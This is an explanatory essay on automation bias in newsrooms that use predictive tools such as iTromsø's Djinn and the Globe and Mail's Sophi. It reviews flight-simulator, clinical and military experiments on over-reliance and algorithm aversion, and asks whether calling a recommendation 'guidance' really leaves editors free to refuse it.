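# Automation bias and editorial judgement in newsrooms that use predictive recommendations

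## What newsroom prediction systems do

News organisations use software to estimate how many people will read a story, whether a council document contains news, whether a video is genuine, or who has won an election. The software turns each estimate into advice for editors. An editor starting a morning shift may open a dashboard and find a ranked list of forty items, each with a headline, a two-line summary and a number such as 87 or 0.62. She can ignore the ranking, but it determines which items she sees first and, on a busy day, which she sees at all.

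A *predictive recommendation* is advice to an editor based on a system's estimate of something not yet known. The number beside each item is its *score*. A score is a probability only if someone has shown that it matches observed frequencies, a property statisticians call calibration, but people tend to read scores as probabilities without checking this. Predictive tools help small newsrooms find stories they would otherwise miss. They also expose editors to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or on the absence of advice, instead of other available evidence.

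### What the systems predict

Some systems predict audience response. The Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail built one called Sophi, which values articles by the registrations, subscription payments or engagement they bring, according to Mather Economics' *AI in the newsroom*, a vendor's page. *I am an editor, what can AI do for me*, an article for a journalists' trade site, describes a journalist uploading a story, looking at the recommendation, and either confirming it or overriding it by hand. It also argues, reasonably, that an algorithm that places stories by their audience takes away the advantage of prominent reporters, who sometimes monopolise a front page.

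Others predict the news value of documents or events. One example is Djinn, which the Norwegian local paper iTromsø developed with IBM. According to the Online News Association's *Case Study*, Djinn collects more than 12,000 PDF documents a month from municipal archives, ranks them by relevance and summarises them, and journalists then choose which to pursue. Journalists helped to design the scoring system used for the ranking, Henriksson (2025) reports in *A small Norwegian newsroom punches above its weight*. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, calls the use of such tools "computational news discovery". In *Computational News Discovery*, Diakopoulos (2020) applies the term to any use of algorithms that orients editors towards potential news before publication.

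Some of these tools don't predict anything. Diakopoulos (2019), in *Journalistic Data Mining*, gives the example of a Los Angeles Times system that reads the arrest reports police departments send by email, sorts them by bail amount and highlights people with certain jobs, such as teacher or judge. The bail amount is a fact in the record, and a person wrote the rule that large bail is interesting. A predictive system replaces that rule with a pattern that software has fitted to past examples, though the resulting list may look the same to the reporter.

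Verification desks, which check material from outside the newsroom, can use systems that estimate whether it is authentic. A typical output is a veracity score for an image from social media. Election desks use models that combine partial returns with past results and survey data to estimate, while officials are still counting, whether the trailing candidate can catch up. The desk then decides whether to declare a winner.

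These predictions differ in how easily anyone can find out that they were wrong. A newsroom can check a readership forecast within hours and an election projection once the count ends. Whether a video is authentic is a matter of fact, but proof may come late or never. No later event settles whether a document was newsworthy. If an editor ignores one that the system ranked highly, and no rival picks it up, nobody learns whether the ranking or the editor was right. The consequences of error also differ. A bad ranking usually means that a newsroom misses a story or wastes an hour, whereas a bad authenticity score or election projection can lead it to publish a falsehood on the front page.

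A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, fits awkwardly into this scheme. An editor can ask one whether a story deserves the top slot or whether a photograph looks fake, and it will answer in fluent prose, perhaps with a score out of ten. Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026), in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, contrast this with a news recommender whose designers write down a ranking formula, because a newsroom can adjust its instructions to a language model but is ultimately dealing with a black box. Unless someone has built and tested the model for the purpose, the newsroom has no stated outcome to check the score against.

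### From past data to an editor's decision

Reporters at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution wanted to find doctors whom medical boards had disciplined for sexual misconduct. They had collected more than 100,000 board documents from across the United States, and reading them all would have taken thousands of hours. *Journalistic Data Mining* describes how the team built a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to narrow the search.

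Reporters began by reading hundreds of past documents and tagging each as "interesting" or "not interesting". That tag was the *target*, the measurable outcome the team built the system to predict. Jeff Ernsthausen, the data journalist on the project, also noted terms that pointed towards or away from misconduct. The word "breast" alone was a poor guide because it could appear in a negligence case involving breast cancer.

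The team then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that gives each term a weight and adds up the weights of the terms a document contains. If the sum is *z*, the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. In an invented example, every document starts at −2, "breast" adds 1, "chaperone" adds 2.5 and "cancer" subtracts 2. A document with "breast" and "chaperone" reaches *z* = 1.5 and a score of 0.82. One with "breast" and "cancer" reaches *z* = −3 and a score of 0.05. The weights reflect which words went together with which tags in the documents that reporters had already read, not any understanding of what a doctor did.

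A newsroom can turn scores into advice either by ranking the items, so that people read from the top until they run out of time, or by setting a threshold and passing on only the items above it. The Atlanta classifier cut the number of documents to about a tenth. It was 84 percent accurate at telling whether a document was likely to yield a case, but that figure doesn't show how many real cases were among the documents it excluded. Reporters spent months on the remaining documents and found more than 2,400 doctors. Ernsthausen said the team might have settled for a regional story without the classifier.

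Designers also choose what the journalist sees on screen. *Understanding Practices around Computational News Discovery Tools* (2023) presents a prototype for science reporters that displayed a newsworthiness score for each scientific article, a second score for how well it suited particular outlets, and a set of suggested angles. A list of only the titles, in the same order, would be less persuasive but also less informative. Djinn shows a summary with each document, so the reporter doesn't need to open the file, but her first impression depends on the summary.

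The editor decides last and may have little time to do so. The Online News Association reports that journalists at iTromsø once spent two to three hours a day searching archives and now spend ten minutes reviewing potential stories. Twelve thousand documents a month is about 400 a day. Even if only a tenth of them mattered to Tromsø, ten minutes would allow fifteen seconds for each. So the reporters can't be checking the ranking against all the documents, and they rely on it when deciding which ones not to read.

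Accounts of how much time Djinn saves differ. Henriksson quotes the paper's head of AI, Lars Adrian Giske, as saying that it cut the work from two hours to five minutes, while IBM's *How iTromsø and Polaris Media advance the journalistic mission through AI scaling* (2026) says from two hours to fifteen minutes. All these figures seem to come from people who built, use or sell the tool, though they agree that the saving is large. Djinn also helped to produce six cover stories for iTromsø in a single week, which is better evidence of its value. IBM claims that reporters now overlook fewer cases but gives no count, which would require reading a sample of the low-ranked documents.

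### The target as a stand-in

*Newsworthiness* is an editor's judgement that something deserves coverage. Diakopoulos (2019) argues that it comes from a process of judgement, to which algorithms now contribute, rather than being a property of events themselves. He cites a review that lists fifteen news values, including conflict, surprise, exclusivity and relevance, and their importance varies with the kind of reporting. No single measure captures all of these values, so developers have to choose something countable that tends to correlate with newsworthiness.

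A system can be trained to predict front-page placement. Spangher, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling "Newsworthiness" for Lead-Generation Across Corpora*, trained a model to predict which published articles had run on the front page, then used it to rank court cases, bills and council minutes. On articles it had not seen, the model reached an AUC of 0.93, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen front-page article above a randomly chosen other article 93 percent of the time. On government records, the AUC was 0.88 when checked against experts' judgements, a strong result for a model trained only on newspaper articles. One of its top picks among council minutes was a rule withholding funds for the 2026 World Cup unless the U.S. Soccer Federation paid its women's and men's teams equitably, which already reads like a front-page story. A model of front pages is unlikely to rank a drainage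 contract highly, even one that matters enormously to a neighbourhood, because it probably doesn't resemble a front-page story.

A model can also be trained to predict whether a newspaper covered an item at all. *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents* (Spangher, 2023) used the San Francisco Chronicle's coverage of local policy items. A model with this target learns one newsroom's habits, which is what an editor would want if those habits are good. But if the paper has neglected a subject for years, the model will score that subject low, and the low score will look like evidence that the subject isn't newsworthy.

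Training on the news values themselves doesn't remove the difficulty. In *The Learnability Hierarchy of News Values*, Andersen trained classifiers to recognise ten news values in Danish journalism and found three tiers of performance. "Unexpectedness" was among the easy values because writers signal it with consistent surface markers, while others were hard to classify. A language model had labelled the 59,108 training sentences, so the results show which values software can learn from another system's labels, but not directly which it can learn from editors. A score built this way would still probably give more weight to values that are evident in the wording.

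The gap between measure and judgement is most visible with audience targets, where either can fall short. In *Predicting the success of news content*, Jääskeläinen (2020) writes that newsrooms experimenting with data seem at some point to find that they are not producing what the algorithm predicts people would like to read. He does not treat this as a purely commercial matter, since only about a third of the British audience thinks that the media pick the right subjects. Editors' judgement is therefore no gold standard, but the Sophi routine shows why they may still need to overrule the recommendations. Articles about Donald Trump drew so many readers that the newspaper could not satisfy the demand. Although the system may well have been right about that demand, editors chose to publish fewer of these articles because they were crowding out other important topics.

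### Readers' recommendations and generated text

Recommendations to editors differ from the personalised feeds and "most read" boxes that readers see. Bastian and colleagues describe reader-facing recommenders as ranking stories by popularity, by what similar users have read, by similarity of content, or by a mixture of these. *Recommending news in traditional media companies*, by Gulla, Svendsen and colleagues, discusses systems that tailor the news stream to each reader's interests. One co-author works for Polaris Media, which owns iTromsø, so a single publisher can have an interest in both kinds of system. No editor approves each placement in a personalised feed, and editors influence it mostly through its design. In *These Nordic newsrooms pioneered AI independently of Big Tech*, one publisher told the Reuters Institute that recommenders should not stray too far from what a human would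 usually recommend.

The line between systems that make recommendations to editors and systems that serve readers directly is not always clear. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reports that Business Insider has newsletters for which AI searches its site and chooses stories partly on the basis of audience engagement. An editor can change each draft before it goes out. When she does, the AI's choices serve as recommendations to her, but if she habitually sends drafts unread, they in effect go straight to readers.

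Prediction also differs from text generation, and newsrooms often set separate rules for the two. The New York Times lets its journalists use AI to search large sets of documents but not to write articles, while Business Insider has begun to publish AI-generated stories under a separate byline. But choosing what goes at the top of a story is a news judgement, and a generated draft can include that choice without a score. Press Gazette describes how Reach, a British newspaper group, tried its drafting tool on a 35-page planning document about the demolition of a mill. The tool opened its draft with a detail from page 33, that a local café would be demolished too. Reach published the story, and the café's owner learned from it that she was about to lose her premises.

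### How common the tools are

Adoption figures are rough because surveys usually cover tasks rather than kinds of prediction. Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* draws on responses from 1,004 journalists, collected between August and November 2024. At least once a month, 22 percent used AI for story research and 12 percent for fact-checking, verification or assessing sources. These are upper limits for news-value and authenticity predictions, since they also include journalists who put background questions to a chatbot. The figures are now two years old. About 16 percent used AI for generating ideas, which is closer to asking a language model for an opinion. Sixty percent of respondents reported some AI integration in their newsroom, and three quarters of those called it limited.

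The nearest figure for audience response comes from a Digiday survey, in which 37 percent of respondents said their companies use AI for content recommendation. That figure probably includes many systems that recommend content to readers and never advise an editor. Only a small number of specialist desks use election models, which matter on a few nights a year.

In the British survey, 57 percent of journalists said their main outlet uses only AI tools made by other companies. *Why some journalists are embracing AI after all*, Nicoud's article on IBM's own site, describes how iTromsø's reporters helped teach Djinn what counts as news. An editor whose newsroom bought its system ready-made may never have learned what the score predicts.

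## Automation bias and justified trust

Editors who follow a wrong recommendation may have acted reasonably, for example if the tool has a good record and they had nothing else to go on. The term *automation bias* applies only when they could have used other evidence. The usual definition comes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes their description of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut).

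Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice. For example, a detector rates a video of a flooded street as authentic, and an editor publishes it even though weather records on her other screen show no rain in the city for a month. An *omission error* is missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, a ranking tool puts a waste contract near the bottom of the day's council documents, and a reporter leaves it unopened even though a councillor complained to him about the contract the day before. In both cases, the journalist had evidence available that contradicted the tool. Without that evidence, the newsroom would still have made a mistake, but nobody could attribute it to automation bias.

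Omission errors are harder to notice because an unread contract usually leaves no trace. A newsroom that judges a tool by the mistakes it remembers will probably undercount omission errors.

### Other reasons for following a tool

Complacency means assuming that all is well and no longer monitoring. It overlaps with automation bias, since a complacent reporter is likely to make omission errors, but it is a state of attention rather than a mistake. A reporter can be complacent for months without harm if the tool happens to miss nothing. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, treats commission errors as the clearer sign of automation bias, because a person who acts on advice has at least noticed it.

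Anchoring is the tendency of a first number to draw later estimates towards it, wherever that number came from. An editor who expects 20,000 readers for a story may say 50,000 after seeing a forecast of 80,000, and she might have done the same if a colleague had said 80,000. To show that the machine itself matters, researchers have to compare its advice with identical advice from a person, which many experiments don't do.

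Some editors follow a dashboard because their manager counts the clicks. Their own judgement hasn't changed, and in private they would choose a different lead story. Teaching them about the tool's errors would change little, because they already know about the errors and are responding to their incentives.

Reasonable trust is the hardest of these to separate from automation bias, because when a good tool fails, an editor who trusted it sensibly makes the same mistake as one who trusted it blindly. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that even the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why such errors happen and so lead to ineffective remedies. Training, for instance, is a popular remedy but doesn't address every cause. It is safest to use *over-reliance* only for an outcome, in which someone follows wrong advice but would have decided correctly without it. Used this way, the term doesn't imply that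 the person was lazy or credulous.

### The flight-simulator experiment

The founding experiment compared people who had a computer aid with people who did the same task without one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the result in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same study, since the numbers match.

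Eighty undergraduates completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and the action to take. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

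Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent. Those without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these participants followed all six.

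They did this even though they did not think the aid was infallible. On average, they estimated that it announced about 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent. So people can have a rather low opinion of a tool and still follow its recommendations. An editor's claim that she is sceptical of the ranking is therefore weak evidence of how she uses it.

According to the abstract of the published paper, participants without the aid did better than those with it. The totals in the NASA report show the opposite, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.68 without it. The abstract's claim fits the 12 events on which the aid failed, where participants who had it gave about six fewer correct responses. On the 88 events where it worked, they gave about eleven more. The aid therefore produced a net gain of five correct responses, even though participants followed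 its wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time.

That balance depends on how often the tool fails. If participants had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the gain would have disappeared once the aid failed on about a fifth of events, though in practice they might have grown warier. Goddard cites a 2007 study that put the break-even point lower, at about 70 percent reliability.

Professional experience did not prevent automation bias among pilots in a related simulation. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that nearly all of them shut down an engine after receiving a false message that it was on fire, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

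In a second student experiment in the NASA report, 48 people worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference to either kind of error. The second crew members were also doing multiplication problems, so a second person whose only job is to check might still help. But the result suggests that a second editor glancing at the same dashboard is not much of a safeguard.

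### Medicine and other fields

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) is the best-known systematic review of the subject. According to the blog Ethical Psychology (2026), it covers 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and research on human-computer interaction. The blog also repeats the review's most quoted result, that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. The version of the review in Goddard's doctoral thesis shows that this figure comes from only four of the studies, all in healthcare.

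In those four studies, clinicians who saw wrong advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases (54 percent), compared with 172 of 407 (42 percent) for clinicians who saw no advice. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Wrong advice increased errors, but counting everyone who agreed with it would overstate the effect, since most of those errors would probably have happened anyway.

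For Goddard, the clearest measure is instead how often people switch from a right answer after seeing wrong advice. In four studies, this happened in 6 to 11 percent of cases. In one of them, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6 percent of cases and from a wrong answer to a right one in 12 percent. In another, they switched from right to wrong in 7 percent of cases, but their share of correct answers rose from 29 to 50 percent. As in the flight simulator, people were sometimes misled by the tools but did better overall with them.

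A mammography experiment produced far larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent, so experience clearly reduced the effect but did not remove it. These drops overstate the damage done by wrong suggestions, because they compare radiologists given wrong suggestions with radiologists helped by correct ones, rather than with radiologists working unaided.

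Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found more mixed results. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with 702 members of the public in nine countries, matched for age and university education. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could have checked the advice against the picture. The rate was 9.0 percent among the public and 3.9 percent among the cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

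The researchers think military education may explain the cadets' lower rate. That is plausible, but the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice rounds compared with 52 percent for the public, and people who are good at a task have less reason to switch. The surveys also took place at different times, the public's in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025.

In the same experiment, some participants heard that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a human analyst. Members of the public changed their answer 12.1 percent of the time for the AI and 11.1 percent for the analyst. For cadets, the figures were 6.5 and 6.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. At least in this task, much of what looks like deference to a machine may be the effect of getting advice from anyone.

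Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from online crowd workers, who earned more by working fast and had no stake in tasks such as judging whether an offender would commit another crime. When experts did something close to their normal work, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent. Effort seems to be part of the explanation. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work.

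A clinical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. An algorithm performed close to chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence against automation bias, which would show up mainly in cases where the chatbot was wrong. A comparison of all the notes could easily miss those cases.

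These findings all come from outside journalism, though researchers have also tested journalists who use deepfake detectors. An experienced editor resembles the experts doing familiar work, who showed the weakest bias. But an editor working through forty low-stakes items may behave more like the crowd workers. Participants in the flight simulator also had a second source of information that was always right, which newsrooms often lack. A verification desk may have something close to it, such as an original file or a witness, but an editor deciding whether a story is newsworthy has nothing comparable.

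### Rejecting good advice

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants' pay depended on the accuracy of forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Participants chose between the forecasts of a statistical model and those of a human, who in some experiments was the participant. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had also watched it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

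*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), by contrast, found that people gave advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm than when told the same advice came from other people. Participants estimated quantities such as a person's weight from a photograph or a song's position in the charts, then received advice and could revise their estimates. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

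The two sets of results are compatible if trust depends largely on whether people have seen the algorithm fail. The participants who turned against the model in Dietvorst's experiments had seen it make mistakes, and most of Logg's had not. If so, editors are likely to abandon a readership forecast, whose errors appear on the dashboard the same afternoon, sooner than a document ranking, whose errors nobody sees. That would be unfortunate, because the visible errors are the ones a newsroom can measure and correct. Nobody seems to have tested whether editors behave this way.

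### Measuring reliance

To find out whether advice helped or harmed a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. Participants in these studies usually decide first, then see the advice and may change their minds. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty used this method, and 20 used laypeople as participants. Trust questionnaires can't replace this method, because a person can report high trust in a system and still reject its advice, or report low trust and follow it.

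Take an invented example with 100 yes-or-no decisions. An editor working alone gets 70 right, and the tool gets 80 right. Their mistakes only partly overlap:

| Editor alone | Tool | Decisions | After the editor sees the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | All 56 stay right |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | She keeps 8 right answers and gives up 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | She corrects 15 and stays wrong on 9 |
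| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | All 6 stay wrong |

She followed the tool in 6 of the 14 cases where she was right and it was wrong, so her over-reliance is 43 percent. *Under-reliance* is rejecting advice that is right when one's own decision is wrong. She did this in 9 of the 24 cases where the tool was right and she was wrong, or 38 percent. With the tool, she loses six right answers and gains fifteen, so her total rises from 70 to 79 and she is a better editor despite clear automation bias.

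The other 62 decisions can't be used to measure reliance because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that agreed with their first decision. A newsroom log might show that this editor's final decisions matched the tool's advice 83 times out of 100. That rate could be mistaken for rubber-stamping, since 62 of the matches would have occurred even if she had never seen the recommendations.

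Published rates of automation bias are hard to compare because researchers count different errors and divide by different totals. One common measure counts every wrong decision that agrees with wrong advice, including those the person would have got wrong anyway. By that measure, the editor's over-reliance is 12/20, or 60 percent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, follows Goddard in counting only right judgements that wrong advice overturned. If that count is divided by all decisions, as in the 6 to 11 percent from the medical studies, the same editor's rate is 6 percent. Small samples also make the rates imprecise. With only 14 relevant cases, a measured rate of 43 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21 to 67 percent.

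A newsroom could collect such data by hiding the recommendation until the editor has recorded her own choice, at least for a sample of items. It would also need to know which decisions were right. For newsworthiness, that means asking a panel of editors, whose judgement is also open to dispute.

### When trust is justified

If the editor in the example had followed the tool every time, she would have scored 80, one more than she did by judging when to follow it. But her over-reliance rate would have been 14/14, the worst possible. If she had always known whether to believe the tool or herself, she would have scored 94. A low over-reliance rate is not a sensible goal on its own, because the easiest way to achieve it is to ignore the tool, which would return her score to 70.

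This arithmetic counts all mistakes equally, but in a newsroom some are more serious than others. If each of the six lost answers was a fake video she published, and each of the fifteen gains was a minor story she would otherwise have missed, she might well be worse off. She would break even if each loss did two and a half times as much harm as each gain did good.

An editor can check a recommendation before deciding whether to follow it. Checking is worthwhile when the chance that the advice is wrong, multiplied by the chance that a check would reveal the error and by the harm the error would do, exceeds the effort of checking. If the tool is wrong one time in five and a ten-minute check catches half of its errors, the check is worthwhile whenever a mistake would be worse than losing 100 minutes of work. Publishing a fake clearly meets that threshold, but wasting an hour on a weak story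 does not. An editor who doesn't check advice when only an hour is at stake may therefore be trusting the tool reasonably, even though she will sometimes be wrong.

To judge when to trust the tool, an editor needs to know roughly how often it is wrong on items like the one in front of her. Kahn and colleagues described some of their advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time for advisers described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent for those still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the cadets' seemingly more discerning response did not reflect any real difference in the advisers' accuracy. An editor who relies on a vendor's account of its testing may be in the same position.

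## What it means to call a recommendation guidance

Publishers usually describe a recommendation as guidance and say that an editor makes the final decision. If that is true in practice, the editor can limit the harm from bad advice by rejecting it.

### What publishers promise

The Independent, a British news site, has converted its 40-year archive into a form that software can search by meaning. As journalists write, an AI agent uses the archive to alert them to earlier coverage of their subject and offer context for the new article. These prompts are predictive recommendations because they depend on an estimate of which old articles are relevant. The chief executive, Christian Broughton, told a Press Gazette event that it is "the human's responsibility to say, 'Yes, I want that', or 'no, I don't'". The Independent's published policy has "one golden rule", that a human editor must sign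 off everything AI produces, even in minor uses.

Others make similar promises. At the same event, Reach's chief content officer, David Higgerson, said that the journalist is "in control of what is published". Reuters has one tool that suggests headlines and another that picks out newsworthy facts from source material. Its journalists make the final decision and are responsible for the content. Reuters logs the use of the tools but does not disclose it to readers. Poynter (2025), an American journalism institute, offers a template policy in which newsrooms promise that editors review the tools and that "we build them to be turned off or bypassed if needed". Suppliers also present their products as support, and IBM describes Djinn as a way to advance iTromsø's journalistic mission.

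Most of these are statements of intent that a publisher can revise at any time. WTOP News' *Growing more complex by the day* (2026) reports that 57 of the NewsGuild union's 283 contracts with American news organisations mention AI. Journalists at ProPublica, an investigative outlet, wanted their contract to include commitments on disclosure and the role of humans. A company spokesman replied that "it would be a mistake to freeze editorial decisions in a contract". That is a fair objection, since the technology changes every few months, but an editor under pressure to accept a tool's advice gets little protection from a promise her employer can withdraw.

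A contract gives an editor more protection. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*, an arbitrator found that Politico had broken its agreement with staff by launching two AI products without the notice, bargaining or human oversight the agreement required. One product summarised live political events and the other built reports for subscribers. Neither advised editors, but the ruling shows that a promise of human oversight can be enforceable.

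### The argument from refusal

The promises rest on the argument that editors still make the decisions because they can refuse any recommendation, and that the tool therefore leaves their judgement intact.

The term "guidance" fits the archive prompts well, because a journalist can read the suggested context, reject it, and publish the article without it. It fits less well when the tool ranks an item too low for anyone to see, when its advice takes effect unless somebody undoes it, or when journalists must explain rejecting its advice but not following it.

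Djinn ranks roughly 400 documents a day at iTromsø, far more than reporters can open. A reporter can refuse the top recommendation by not pursuing it, but she can't refuse the implied advice to ignore document 350 in the same way, because she doesn't know what the document says. She could scroll down to it, so the first premise is technically true. The second premise fails because she has made no decision about document 350. A defender of the argument might answer that the newsroom exercised judgement when it chose to rely on the ranking. That choice may be sensible, but it is a judgement about the ranking in general, and nobody has judged whether this particular document deserves coverage.

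Defaults show that the first premise is ambiguous. Suppose a homepage tool places 30 stories each morning, and moving one takes the editor 40 seconds. She can refuse any single placement, but refusing all 30 would take 20 minutes. If she has five minutes, she can move at most seven. If she looked at the other 23 and was content with them, she did decide. But the page would look the same if she had never looked, so her power to refuse doesn't show that she decided anything. Effort also changes what people do, as the data-labelling experiment showed.

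Now suppose that an editor who rejects a tool's advice must write a note to her manager, while an editor who accepts it writes nothing. Both premises seem to hold, since she can refuse and the choice is hers. But her choice no longer depends only on the merits of the advice. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *H* the cost of a mistake in either direction, and *e* the extra cost of refusing. Following the advice has an expected cost of *pH*, and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*H* + *e*. Refusing is cheaper only when

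*p* > 1/2 + *e*/(2*H*).

If refusing takes no extra effort, she should refuse whenever the advice is more likely wrong than right. If the note takes four minutes and a mistake would waste ten, she should refuse only when she thinks the advice is at least 70 percent likely to be wrong. From her own point of view, it would then be sensible to follow advice that she thinks is 65 percent likely to be wrong. For a mistake as bad as losing 400 minutes of work, the threshold is 50.5 percent. A small effort to refuse therefore matters little when she decides whether to publish a doubtful video, but it can matter a lot for the dozens of minor choices that make up a day's coverage. The same formula applies to the effort of undoing a default.

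It can be reasonable to ask editors for a written reason when they override a recommendation. If a video detector is more accurate than the editors who use it, this requirement may prevent them from dismissing warnings carelessly, and a newsroom may well want publishing against a warning to be harder than waiting. But the requirement gives the detector's output more weight than the word "guidance" suggests, and the newsroom should acknowledge that.

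The conclusion doesn't follow even where both premises hold. *FAccT-Checked*, a review of research on AI in journalism (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), divides editorial authority into three parts: the right to choose what gets published, recognition as someone whose claims to knowledge are legitimate, and responsibility for the outcome. The power to refuse a recommendation secures only the right to choose. An editor can keep that right and still let a ranking determine what she considers news. Participants in the flight-simulator experiment were free to ignore the computer aid but often followed its wrong instructions.

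Sorrentino and colleagues argue that newsrooms hand authority to language models in this way without adopting a policy of doing so. The causes they list include automation bias, the use of tools within everyday workflows, and the models' ability to imitate a publication's voice. Their interpretive review of 209 publications and other records makes this process plausible but doesn't measure how much authority has moved.

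### Wire services and other filters

One reply is that editors have never worked without filters. They learn of distant events from wire services such as Reuters and the Associated Press, and they plan the day from news agendas, which are lists of expected events compiled by others. Diakopoulos draws on gatekeeping theory, the study of how some information gets into the news and the rest doesn't. In this theory, the influences on selection include journalists' own biases, newsroom routines, advertisers, governments and the wider culture. If editorial judgement survived all of these, it isn't obvious why a ranked list should threaten it.

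Felix Simon's research, based on 143 interviews across 34 news organisations in the United States, Britain and Germany, gives some support to this view. *How AI reshapes editorial authority in journalism* (Price, 2025) summarises his findings as evolution rather than revolution. In many cases AI influences news judgement by steering editors' attention, for example with performance figures or predictions of audience interest, rather than replacing them. But these nudges also shift a newsroom's priorities over time, and the effects remain hard to measure.

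The reply is right that Djinn should be compared with earlier filters, not with an editor who reads everything. Reporters in Tromsø weren't reading every document before Djinn either, so ranking a document near the bottom changes little if nobody would have opened it anyway.

An editor who ran whatever the wire sent wasn't exercising much judgement, so the reply doesn't show that the judgement of a successor who defers to software is intact. It does show that software isn't a special case, and that each filter needs to be assessed on its details.

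How easily an editor can question a recommendation depends on where it comes from. An editor can compare Reuters with the Associated Press, or call a wire's news desk and ask why it led on a particular story. She may find nobody who can answer the same question about a ranking bought from a vendor. Some software, though, is easier to question than a wire service. Tadam, one of the systems Diakopoulos describes, alerts reporters when a document matches filters they have set, so they know the criteria and can change them. His interviews in 2017 and 2018 with 18 people who had built or used such tools also pointed to a need for tools that journalists can configure.

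One filter can also select from the output of another. Reuters now offers a service that lets a customer's AI agent search Reuters' live feeds and archive for relevant pictures, video and data while a journalist writes. Reuters journalists have already selected that material. The agent then selects from it again, and the customer's journalist may see only what the agent returns.

### Conditions for optional advice

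These cases suggest four conditions under which an editor is free to refuse advice in practice as well as on paper.

She must be able to see the alternatives. For a document ranking, she should be able to view the low-ranked items, perhaps in date order, and have time to open a few, but she needn't read all 400.

Refusing a recommendation must take about as little effort as accepting it. If one click accepts a placement, one click should undo it, and a newsroom that asks for reasons for refusals should also ask for them for at least a sample of acceptances. In the formula above, *e* should be small compared with *H*. This requirement is stricter for minor decisions than for serious ones, because four minutes of paperwork that would be trivial when dealing with a fake video is a lot for a misplaced brief.

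She also needs enough information to disagree, which a score of 87 alone doesn't provide. The source document, a statement of what the score predicts, and the tool's error rate on similar items would let her form her own view.

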